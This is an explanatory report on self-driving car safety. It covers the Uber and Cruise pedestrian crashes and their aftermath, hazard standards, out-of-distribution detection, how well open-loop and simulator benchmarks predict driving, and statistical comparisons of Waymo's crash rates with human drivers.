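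What the car did after the impact is harder to excuse. The software's response depended on where on the car the contact had occurred. Just before the impact, the laser sensors it used to determine this had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane, and the software concluded that the collision was on the car's side. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a less severe response, pulling over to the outermost lane.

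The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed where it was. But the stored map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software calculated that the car still had to move. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car set off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

The manoeuvre ended because a monitor for mechanical faults detected that the left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop 5.8 seconds after the impact. The car came to rest three seconds later. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking what had happened.

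The software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. Unlike in Tempe, its unstable label for her did not affect what the car did after the collision, because the software treated any small object as if it might be a person.

The disclosure failure began the next morning. At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise engineer posted on an internal channel that the car had moved after the impact with the woman underneath. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials that day. In those meetings, staff tried to play a 45-second video of the whole event and waited for questions. Internet problems interrupted the video in most of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging unprompted. Journalists saw only a shorter clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the National Highway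 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

Quinn Emanuel found serious leadership failures but no proof that employees had set out to deceive regulators. The firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. This admission makes Quinn Emanuel's conclusion look too generous, at least for the written reports.

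### What each crash cost

The Tempe crash killed the woman. Uber settled with members of her family for an undisclosed sum, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona suspended Uber's testing a week later, and in May 2018 Uber closed its Tempe operation, which had employed 254 test drivers. Uber resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, but only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

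Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival developer, in December 2020. The crash was only part of the reason. In April 2019, a year after the crash, Toyota, Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit, which they would have been unlikely to do if the crash had destroyed its prospects. By the time of the sale, the unit was still losing money and the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business. The crash halted Uber's road testing for nine months and probably weakened its position against competitors, but Uber might well have sold the unit anyway because it needed years of further funding.

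The woman in San Francisco survived with serious injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company soon paused its driverless service everywhere and recalled all 950 of its driving systems. It said a software update would have kept the car stationary after the collision. In January 2024 it offered $75,000 to settle one state regulator's case about the missing information. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

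The defect alone could explain the recall and a pause of some weeks while Cruise installed the update. The suspension also depended on the disclosure failure, which was central to the order. Quinn Emanuel called it a "self-inflicted wound", which may go too far, because regulators had reason to worry about a car that drives on with a person underneath it. They had also heard many earlier complaints. According to Smart Cities Dive, people had been reporting stranded Cruise cars and erratic driving almost since the service began in summer 2022.

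Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Bid to Resume Rides* (2024) reports that the halt undercut GM's plan to become a transportation company. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The crash and its aftermath contributed to both problems, because Cruise earned no driverless fares while its cars were idle and its competitors kept growing. The crash and its aftermath explain GM's withdrawal better than the Tempe crash explains Uber's sale, although GM would have had to spend a lot more on a robotaxi business in any case.

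### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

In both crashes the sensors registered something, but the designers had not planned for the situation. Cruise had a similar failure earlier, in March 2023, when one of its cars hit the back of an articulated bus. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, says a model estimated the position of the bus's rear using the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. The article argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the people who write the software.

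Design rules largely caused the two later decisions that made things worse, Uber's pause and Cruise's choice of where to stop. A map error also contributed to Cruise's choice. Retraining the perception models might have changed how both crashes unfolded, but it would have left those rules in place for the next unexpected case.

Safety engineers have a standard for hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, calls its subject the "safety of the intended functionality". It divides driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour:

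| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The developers confirm that the car handles it | The developers change the design or restrict where the car drives |
| **Unknown** | No action needed | The developers try to find it through analysis, simulation and road tests |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers have to decide what to do about the known hazards and search for the unknown ones.

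The Tempe crash involved a hazard that Uber already knew about. Uber taught its test drivers to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely saw this. Uber also knew that its software had limits, and it relied on the driver to make up for them. It could have kept its cars off such roads at night, or driven them more slowly, until the software could handle a crossing pedestrian. Its cars had already travelled the route about 50,000 times, so it did not need more driving to discover the problem.

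The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco was closer to an unknown risk. Cruise had rules for collisions, including those with pedestrians, but a wrong estimate of the point of contact and a map error together caused the car to move while someone was underneath. The public version of Exponent's report omits parts of the collision rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise had considered such a case.

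Road testing is a slow way to find rare scenarios. If a situation arises on average once in N miles, the chance of not meeting it in M miles is

e^(−M/N).

The crash caused Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A situation that arises on average once in five million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first five million. A larger fleet encounters rare cases sooner, but Waymo, which had driven far more miles, later had to recall its cars because of how they handled school buses and closed freeway lanes.

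Developers can often easily demonstrate a fix for a scenario they already know about. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed the software knowing how the crash happened, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other unusual situations.

### Would an unfamiliarity alarm have helped?

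Out-of-distribution detection is meant to handle scenarios that nobody has listed. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

A simple score uses the model's own confidence. A classifier produces a raw score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The unfamiliarity score is 1 minus the largest probability. Suppose the raw scores for vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian are 4, 1 and 0. The largest probability is 0.94, so the unfamiliarity score is 0.06. With raw scores of 2, 1.8 and 1.5, the largest probability is 0.41 and the unfamiliarity score rises to 0.59. This method fails when the model is confidently wrong, which can happen with inputs far from its training data.

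Another score measures how far the input lies from the training examples. The network represents each input internally as a list of numbers, f. If μ is the average list for a label and Σ describes how the numbers usually vary together, the squared distance is

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

For a single number, D is how many standard deviations it lies from the average. The detector uses the distance to the nearest label, so an object unlike any of the labels scores high even if the classifier gives its answer a high probability.

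The threshold is a compromise between missed hazards and false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar objects and the car checks 20 objects ten times a second, the detector would raise two false alarms every second. Developers can require an alarm to persist before the car reacts, but this delays the reaction. Uber's one-second pause was also meant to deal with false alarms.

New combinations of familiar things are harder still. Suppose 10% of the objects in the training data are pedestrians and 30% of objects are in a traffic lane away from a crosswalk, but only 0.02% are both. A detector that checks the object and its position separately would miss the rare combination. Scoring them together would flag it, but would also flag thousands of harmless combinations, such as a man carrying a ladder past a parked tractor, so rarity alone is not enough to decide whether the car should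 brake.

Hodge and colleagues recognise this difficulty in their 2025 review and argue that detectors have to cover the interaction between road users and the wider surroundings as well as the data itself. They still consider it hard to tell, in complex environments, when a system has left the conditions it was designed for. The development process they describe also requires developers to decide in advance what the system will do when a monitor raises an alarm.

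In Tempe, that decision would have mattered more than the detector. A detector might well have flagged an object whose label kept changing, but the software already had a crude equivalent in the label "other", which it first applied 5.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the software to treat such objects as stationary, and a better score would have changed nothing if the software still treated them that way. A rule to slow down for any unidentified object near the car's path could have saved the woman, but it would also have caused more unnecessary braking.

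In San Francisco, a detector would probably not have prevented the first contact, because the woman and the Nissan were both familiar and the software had labelled and tracked them correctly. A detector that scored their interaction might have flagged the coming collision between them, but only if its developers had trained it on how road users affect one another. The car would also have needed to slow down in response.

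An alarm could have been more useful after the impact, when the woman was under the car and the software's estimate of her position was poor. The alarm would have had about 1.8 seconds to prevent the car's second movement. Cruise could also have prevented that movement without a detector, by making the car stay stopped after hitting anything that might be a person until remote assistance staff had checked.

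## Driving models scored on recorded data and then made to drive

Most researchers can't test a new driving model on real cars, so they test it on recordings of human driving or in a simulator, as Uber did when it ran new software through a simulation of the Tempe crash. The two kinds of test can rank the same models very differently.

In open-loop scoring, the model receives sensor data from a recorded drive and plans a path for the next few seconds. The evaluator compares this path with the one the human driver took. A common measure is the L2 error, the distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions, averaged over about three seconds.

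In closed-loop testing, the model drives and has to correct its own mistakes. Researchers mostly run these tests in CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic, and count collisions, traffic violations and completed routes.

A closed-loop evaluation can take hours per model, and the same model can score differently from one run to the next. Open-loop scoring is faster and easier to repeat, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether a car can recover from them. Open-loop metrics also often penalise valid alternatives to the recorded driving, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). If the recorded driver passed a parked van at once and the model would first wait for an oncoming car, the L2 error is large even though both choices are safe.

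### Similar errors, very different driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues measured how well a model's open-loop score predicts how it drives. They trained 45 models in CARLA to copy the steering of an automated expert that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The models differed in network depth, training method and amount of training data, from 0.2 to 80 hours. Each model steered through 25 trips per test, while the expert's rules controlled the throttle and brakes.

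The researchers dropped the half of the models with the worst scores on recorded data. Among the rest, in a town and weather new to them, the correlation between steering error on recordings and the share of completed trips had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Differences in steering error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in success.

Two models in the study had the same mean squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one model crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A bad turn takes up little of a recording, so it barely changes the average error.

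Codevilla and colleagues found the same weakness in models that other researchers had trained on real dashboard videos. The best of three models chose the right action 83.3% of the time and the worst 78.0%. On straight roads both were right about 90% of the time, but the gap was much wider in turns, where the best was right 50.7% of the time and the worst 32.4%.

Adding images from two side cameras to the test data, which show the road as it would look if the car had drifted off course, raised the open-loop score's correlation with driving performance to 0.77. Counting how often the error exceeded a tenth of the correct steering angle also worked better than averaging the squared error. In 12 comparisons of similar models, the model that scored best on this count was the best driver ten times, compared with six times for mean squared error.

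### Good scores without cameras

Researchers kept using open-loop scores, and by 2023 many compared their planners on nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded scenes. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that used no cameras or lidar, which they called an "impractical toy". Its input was 21 numbers describing the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two well-known planners that process camera images.

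The test's inputs included part of the answer, because the turn command came from the recording and was "left" if the human driver's car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. The recent positions also came from the human driver. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed these positions and kept the other inputs, and their version still matched the camera-based planners. They also gave UniAD's planner the car's speed and motion, which VAD's planner already had, and added a measure of how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road.

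| Planner | Uses cameras | Average L2 error | Paths that hit another object | Paths that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at the current speed | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network with speed, motion and turn command | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

The small network had the lowest L2 error, and UniAD had the highest of the three trained planners. But the small network's planned paths left the road almost twice as often as UniAD's.

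Li and colleagues calculated that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing at the same speed is usually right. VAD had learned to rely on this. When they replaced all of its camera images with blank ones, its perception failed completely but its planned paths barely changed. When they set the car's speed in its input to 100 metres per second, it planned absurd paths.

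The car's current speed helps a model predict recorded driving because a competent human chose that speed. When the model drives, the speed results from its own earlier decisions, so a model that mostly continues what the car is already doing will continue its own mistakes. An open-loop test cannot reveal this because it returns the car to the human's path before every new prediction.

### Why errors compound

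Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's actions in each situation. Suppose a drive has T steps, and the model takes a wrong action with average probability ε in situations the expert meets. Each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a step spent off the road.

If the car returned to the expert's path right after every mistake, the expected added cost over the drive would be at most

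ε × T.

But a mistake can take the car to a position that appears in none of the expert's recordings, and ε tells us nothing about how the model behaves there. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps. If the chance of a mistake is ε at every step, the expected added cost is at most

ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1) / 2,

or about half of εT². It can be twice as high if the mistakes are concentrated at the start. An average of ε over T steps allows a probability of εT at the first step and zero afterwards. Since a mistake at the first step costs the whole drive, the expected added cost is

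εT × T = εT².

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes do not compound. A model that is right 99.9% of the time on recordings could therefore go wrong for a tenth of the drive on average, and at ten decisions a second that drive lasts only ten seconds. For a drive of 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000, the same as the number of steps, so the score on recordings guarantees nothing about the drive.

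This is a worst case. Mathematicians have constructed problems that reach it, but a car that drifts ten centimetres can usually steer back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, accounted for this with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound then becomes

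u × ε × T,

provided that ε is the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches. With u = 5 and the same numbers as before, this gives 0.5. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u is as large as T and the bound is εT² again.

To lower the error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a model on the expert's drives.
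2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new model, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, the training data cover the mistakes the model tends to make. At least one of the models then does nearly as well, in the situations it reaches, as the best single model could do on all the collected data. Its error may still be higher than the original ε, because a car halfway onto the pavement is harder to drive. The method also needs an expert who can answer a great many questions. The side cameras in the 2018 study are an easier substitute, because they supply views from off the path without anyone having to drive there.

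More recent theory suggests plain imitation is less fragile than the εT² bound implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that total error can grow in proportion to T rather than T², even if developers never consult the expert again. The result requires the model to use the same parameters at every step and to be trained with the logarithmic loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the expert's action. Under these conditions, methods like DAgger have no general advantage.

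The proof also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Both assumptions are doubtful for human drivers. When the expert's actions vary, Foster and colleagues found that growth with T² is unavoidable in general, but can be avoided if mistakes are easy enough to recover from.

### How well newer benchmarks predict closed-loop results

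NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, keeps recorded data but drops the comparison with the human's path. It moves the car along the model's planned path for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and then calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12.

NC drops to zero if the car causes a serious collision, and DAC drops to zero if it leaves the drivable area. Either failure makes the whole score zero. The other terms measure the time left before a possible collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP) and comfort (C). A path that makes 80% of the possible progress and has no other fault scores 0.92.

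*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes that each contain a difficult situation. Bench2Drive's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The researchers found eight models with both scores.

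| Model | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes completed without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 | 30% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 | 50% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |

The two rankings agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. L2 error predicted driving score much less well in a different group of seven models. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two, although the numbers in their table give about −0.14. Neither correlation is statistically significant. UniAD had the lowest L2 error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

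The correlation of 0.90 is encouraging, but it comes from only eight models, and a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. NAVSIM also understates the differences between models. Its scores span about ten points, while the share of routes completed without an infraction ranges from 16% to 70%. Even SparseDriveV2, which has the highest driving score of the 15 models in the wider comparison, fails on three routes in ten. Every route contains a difficult situation, so this figure does not estimate its failure rate in ordinary traffic.

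SafeDrive has the best collision score of the eight on NAVSIM but comes only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because, by their account, the version of the rules used for these results measures slow driving separately. Cautious driving could still have lowered SafeDrive's score in other ways, for example by getting it stuck in traffic. Under the older CARLA rules, a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, one point more than a car that hits nobody but gets two penalties for slowness.

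The second version of NAVSIM also starts the car from slightly altered positions to test whether the model can recover. Another benchmark, HUGSIM, rebuilds recorded scenes in three dimensions so that the car can leave the recorded path and still receive realistic images. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), both still score the path a model plans rather than the path it drives.

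Their main subject is Bench2Drive itself, and they found that its software had been steering for some of the models. Most models output a path, which a controller turns into steering commands. Bench2Drive's standard controller often ignored the model's path and steered towards the next navigation point, in some scenarios more than half of the time. This pulls a drifting car back on course, so it hides the compounding errors that closed-loop tests exist to reveal. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this behaviour off and repeated the test on ten routes:

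- UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and it no longer completed any route successfully.
- VAD's score stayed the same, at about 52.

They also tested a program that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the navigation points. It scored 48.6, close to what both models had scored under the standard rules. Small differences here mean little, because the test used only ten routes and a model's score on Bench2Drive can vary by about five points between runs. But UniAD's drop is far too large to be noise.

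The benchmark had also introduced a covariate shift. In the training data, the navigation point was typically about five metres ahead of the car, but in the test it was roughly ten times as far away and jumped forward in large steps. When the researchers matched the point's placement to the training data, both models gained six to seven points. Bench2Drive's comfort score was also flawed, because it checked the ride second by second and a stationary car passes every check. As a result, the models that got stuck most often scored as the most comfortable.

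*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends testing every model both on real recordings and in a simulator where traffic reacts. This is sensible because the two tests have different weaknesses, but a high score on both doesn't show how the model would drive a physical car.

### From the simulator to the road

Simulators differ from roads in what the sensors record, how the car responds to commands and what other road users do. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026), a lecture by a software-testing researcher in Munich, summarises several experiments that compare the two.

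Simulated camera images have less texture and detail than real ones, and a network can react to differences that a person would hardly notice. Simulated vehicle dynamics are often too simple. If a simulator leaves out a 0.2-second delay in the brakes, a car travelling at 10 metres per second will stop two metres later on the road than in the test. Road users may be the hardest part to simulate. Li and colleagues called realistic modelling of their behaviour an open problem in 2023, and a simulator in which pedestrians cross only at crosswalks could not have produced the Tempe crash.

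One experiment in Stocco's lecture ran the same lane-keeping model in a simulator and on a small physical car. The model chose similar steering angles overall in both, so comparing only the angles would have suggested that the simulator was accurate. But the physical car took a different position in the lane, and the model was less certain of its predictions when driving it. The researchers then corrupted the camera images to provoke failures. Most results from the simulator carried over, but some failures occurred only on the physical car.

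Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco went further in 2025 and compared four set-ups:

| Set-up | Sensor data | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Physical |
| Mixed reality | Real and simulated combined | Physical |
| Real world | Real | Physical |

End-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into driving commands, sometimes failed in simulation but succeeded in the real world. Modular systems, which have separate parts for perception and planning, sometimes did the reverse. Developers therefore cannot correct a simulator's results by subtracting a fixed amount, and comparing the two kinds of system in simulation could favour the wrong one.

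Differences in what the sensors recorded caused more of the failures than differences in how the vehicle moved. This suggests making simulated images more realistic, which generative models can do. But the driving software can still behave differently with a simulated image that looks convincing to a person than with a real one, and Stocco reports that the usual measures of image quality often fail to show this.

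Stocco classes these comparisons as small-scale testing, so they are weaker evidence about a full-size car at speed. His group has since begun testing a Volkswagen Passat with deliberately altered camera images and recorded collisions, road departures and erratic starts. Such tests can expose failures that a simulator misses, but they involve far too little driving to establish a crash rate.

Of the three alternatives to real-world testing, mixed reality came closest to the real results. A physical car drives on a real surface while software adds simulated objects to the car's sensor data, so researchers can make a simulated pedestrian step in front of the car without endangering anyone.

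## Waymo's crash record: how many miles it takes to show safety

Only driving on public roads can establish a crash rate, and Waymo is the only US robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage to calculate it. According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company reports far fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent study largely supports this, but deaths are so rare that the evidence on them is still limited.

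### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its human benchmark uses police reports and mileage estimates from the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.

The comparison uses crashed vehicles per mile on both sides. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's record includes each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

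The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). An earlier paper by the same team, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers.

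Waymo applies the same method to its newer figures. The crash counts below follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation that uses those counts and treats the human rate as exact.

| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
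|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have been in 404. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

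### An independent count

Waymo's own researchers led the peer-reviewed work, so the company is evaluating its own safety. Waymo says anyone can check the results because it publishes its mileage by area, the benchmark data and the report number of each crash. Lin and colleagues accept that an operator often has to be involved, because it holds the mileage data needed for a proper comparison, but they want independent replication wherever possible.

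Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one such check in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is a research organisation funded by US car insurers. The study has not yet been peer reviewed. The researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

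Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation in use, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. Driverless Waymo cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60 to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes.

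The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on only two crashes. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, while other vehicles ran into the back of them 13 times. Waymo's cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher.

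The authors had to judge which crashes people would report. They checked their decisions against signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of those they had marked "maybe" and 16% of the rest. Those shares imply that the police were involved in about 180 crashes across all companies, compared with the 159 the authors counted. Their count may therefore be slightly low, but not by enough to explain a difference of 68%.

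The study also relies on Waymo for the mileage, but Waymo would have had to overstate its miles about threefold to account for the whole difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* needs no mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types. It finds that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes than they do among human drivers, as expected from Waymo's results. This supports the results by crash type but is not evidence about the overall rate.

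According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot know how often their cars crash.

### How much depends on the human benchmark

Waymo and the IIHS both find that Waymo's cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they use very different estimates of the human crash rate. Waymo estimates 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS estimates 1.49. For San Francisco, Waymo's estimate is 6.71, about five times the IIHS's 1.27.

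Waymo's and the IIHS's estimates differ for several reasons. In calculating the human crash rate, Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes per mile, while the IIHS uses the average for the whole urban area. The two estimates also cover different years. In counting crashes involving Waymo's cars, Waymo includes every crash in which someone alleged an injury, whereas the IIHS left out minor ones.

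A comparison deliberately unfair to Waymo, using a broad count of its own crashes (0.67 per million miles) and the IIHS's low human rate (1.49), still gives 55% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the figure would be 47%. The true reduction is probably larger, but the choice of benchmark clearly adds more uncertainty than the narrow interval of 79 to 85% suggests.

An adjustment for **unreported crashes** accounts for part of the gap. About 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. It does not adjust the figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those results do not depend on the estimate.

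**Easier roads** could also make Waymo's cars look safer than they are. In the IIHS data, almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Both studies exclude freeways, and Waymo's weighting by area should remove some of the remaining difference, but neither study can compare crash rates at the same speed limit. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. Research by Waymo found that human crash rates are highest at weekends and at night, peaking between midnight and 4 a.m. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, a benchmark averaged over the whole day understates how often human drivers would crash if they drove at the same times.

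Critics say the average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider it a legitimate comparison because it reflects how people actually drive, but they add that beating it does not make a car "safe". A slightly tougher test uses insurance claims to compare Waymo with human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of this kind by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. People in newer cars can also drive drunk or distracted, so this still does not compare Waymo with a sober and attentive driver.

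Empty cars have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and these crashes were less likely to cause an injury. Waymo responds that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

The comparison leaves out some harm. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records also omit vehicles that weren't touched. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it swerve into each other, the crash isn't counted against the robotaxi. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that crash counts also leave out robotaxis that stop in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles.

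Streetsblog adds that Waymo's cars put extra traffic on the road by driving empty. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. But the net effect depends on what the rides replace. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for each mile of human driving it replaces and still reduce the number of injury crashes. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus or walked, almost every mile adds some risk.

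### The rule of three

If a car has had no serious crashes, its true rate could still be above zero. If such crashes occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn), the same formula as for rare situations in road tests. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

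After n miles without an event, 3/n is therefore the 95% upper bound on the rate. Turned around, the rule gives the number of clean miles needed to show that a fleet does better than human drivers:

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 per million miles | 1.9 million |
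| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

The last row is the best-known result of *Driving to Safety* by Kalra and Paddock (2016). The first three rows use Waymo's benchmarks.

Even a very safe fleet could easily fail the 275-million-mile test. At the human death rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is three. At a rate 80% lower, the expected number is 0.6, and the chance of no deaths is only 55%. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to bring the upper bound on its death rate below the human rate. After two, it would need about 580 million.

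Waymo's total of 271 million miles is close to 275 million, but these miles can't be called death-free. Waymo includes deaths under "serious injury or worse" without publishing a separate count, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

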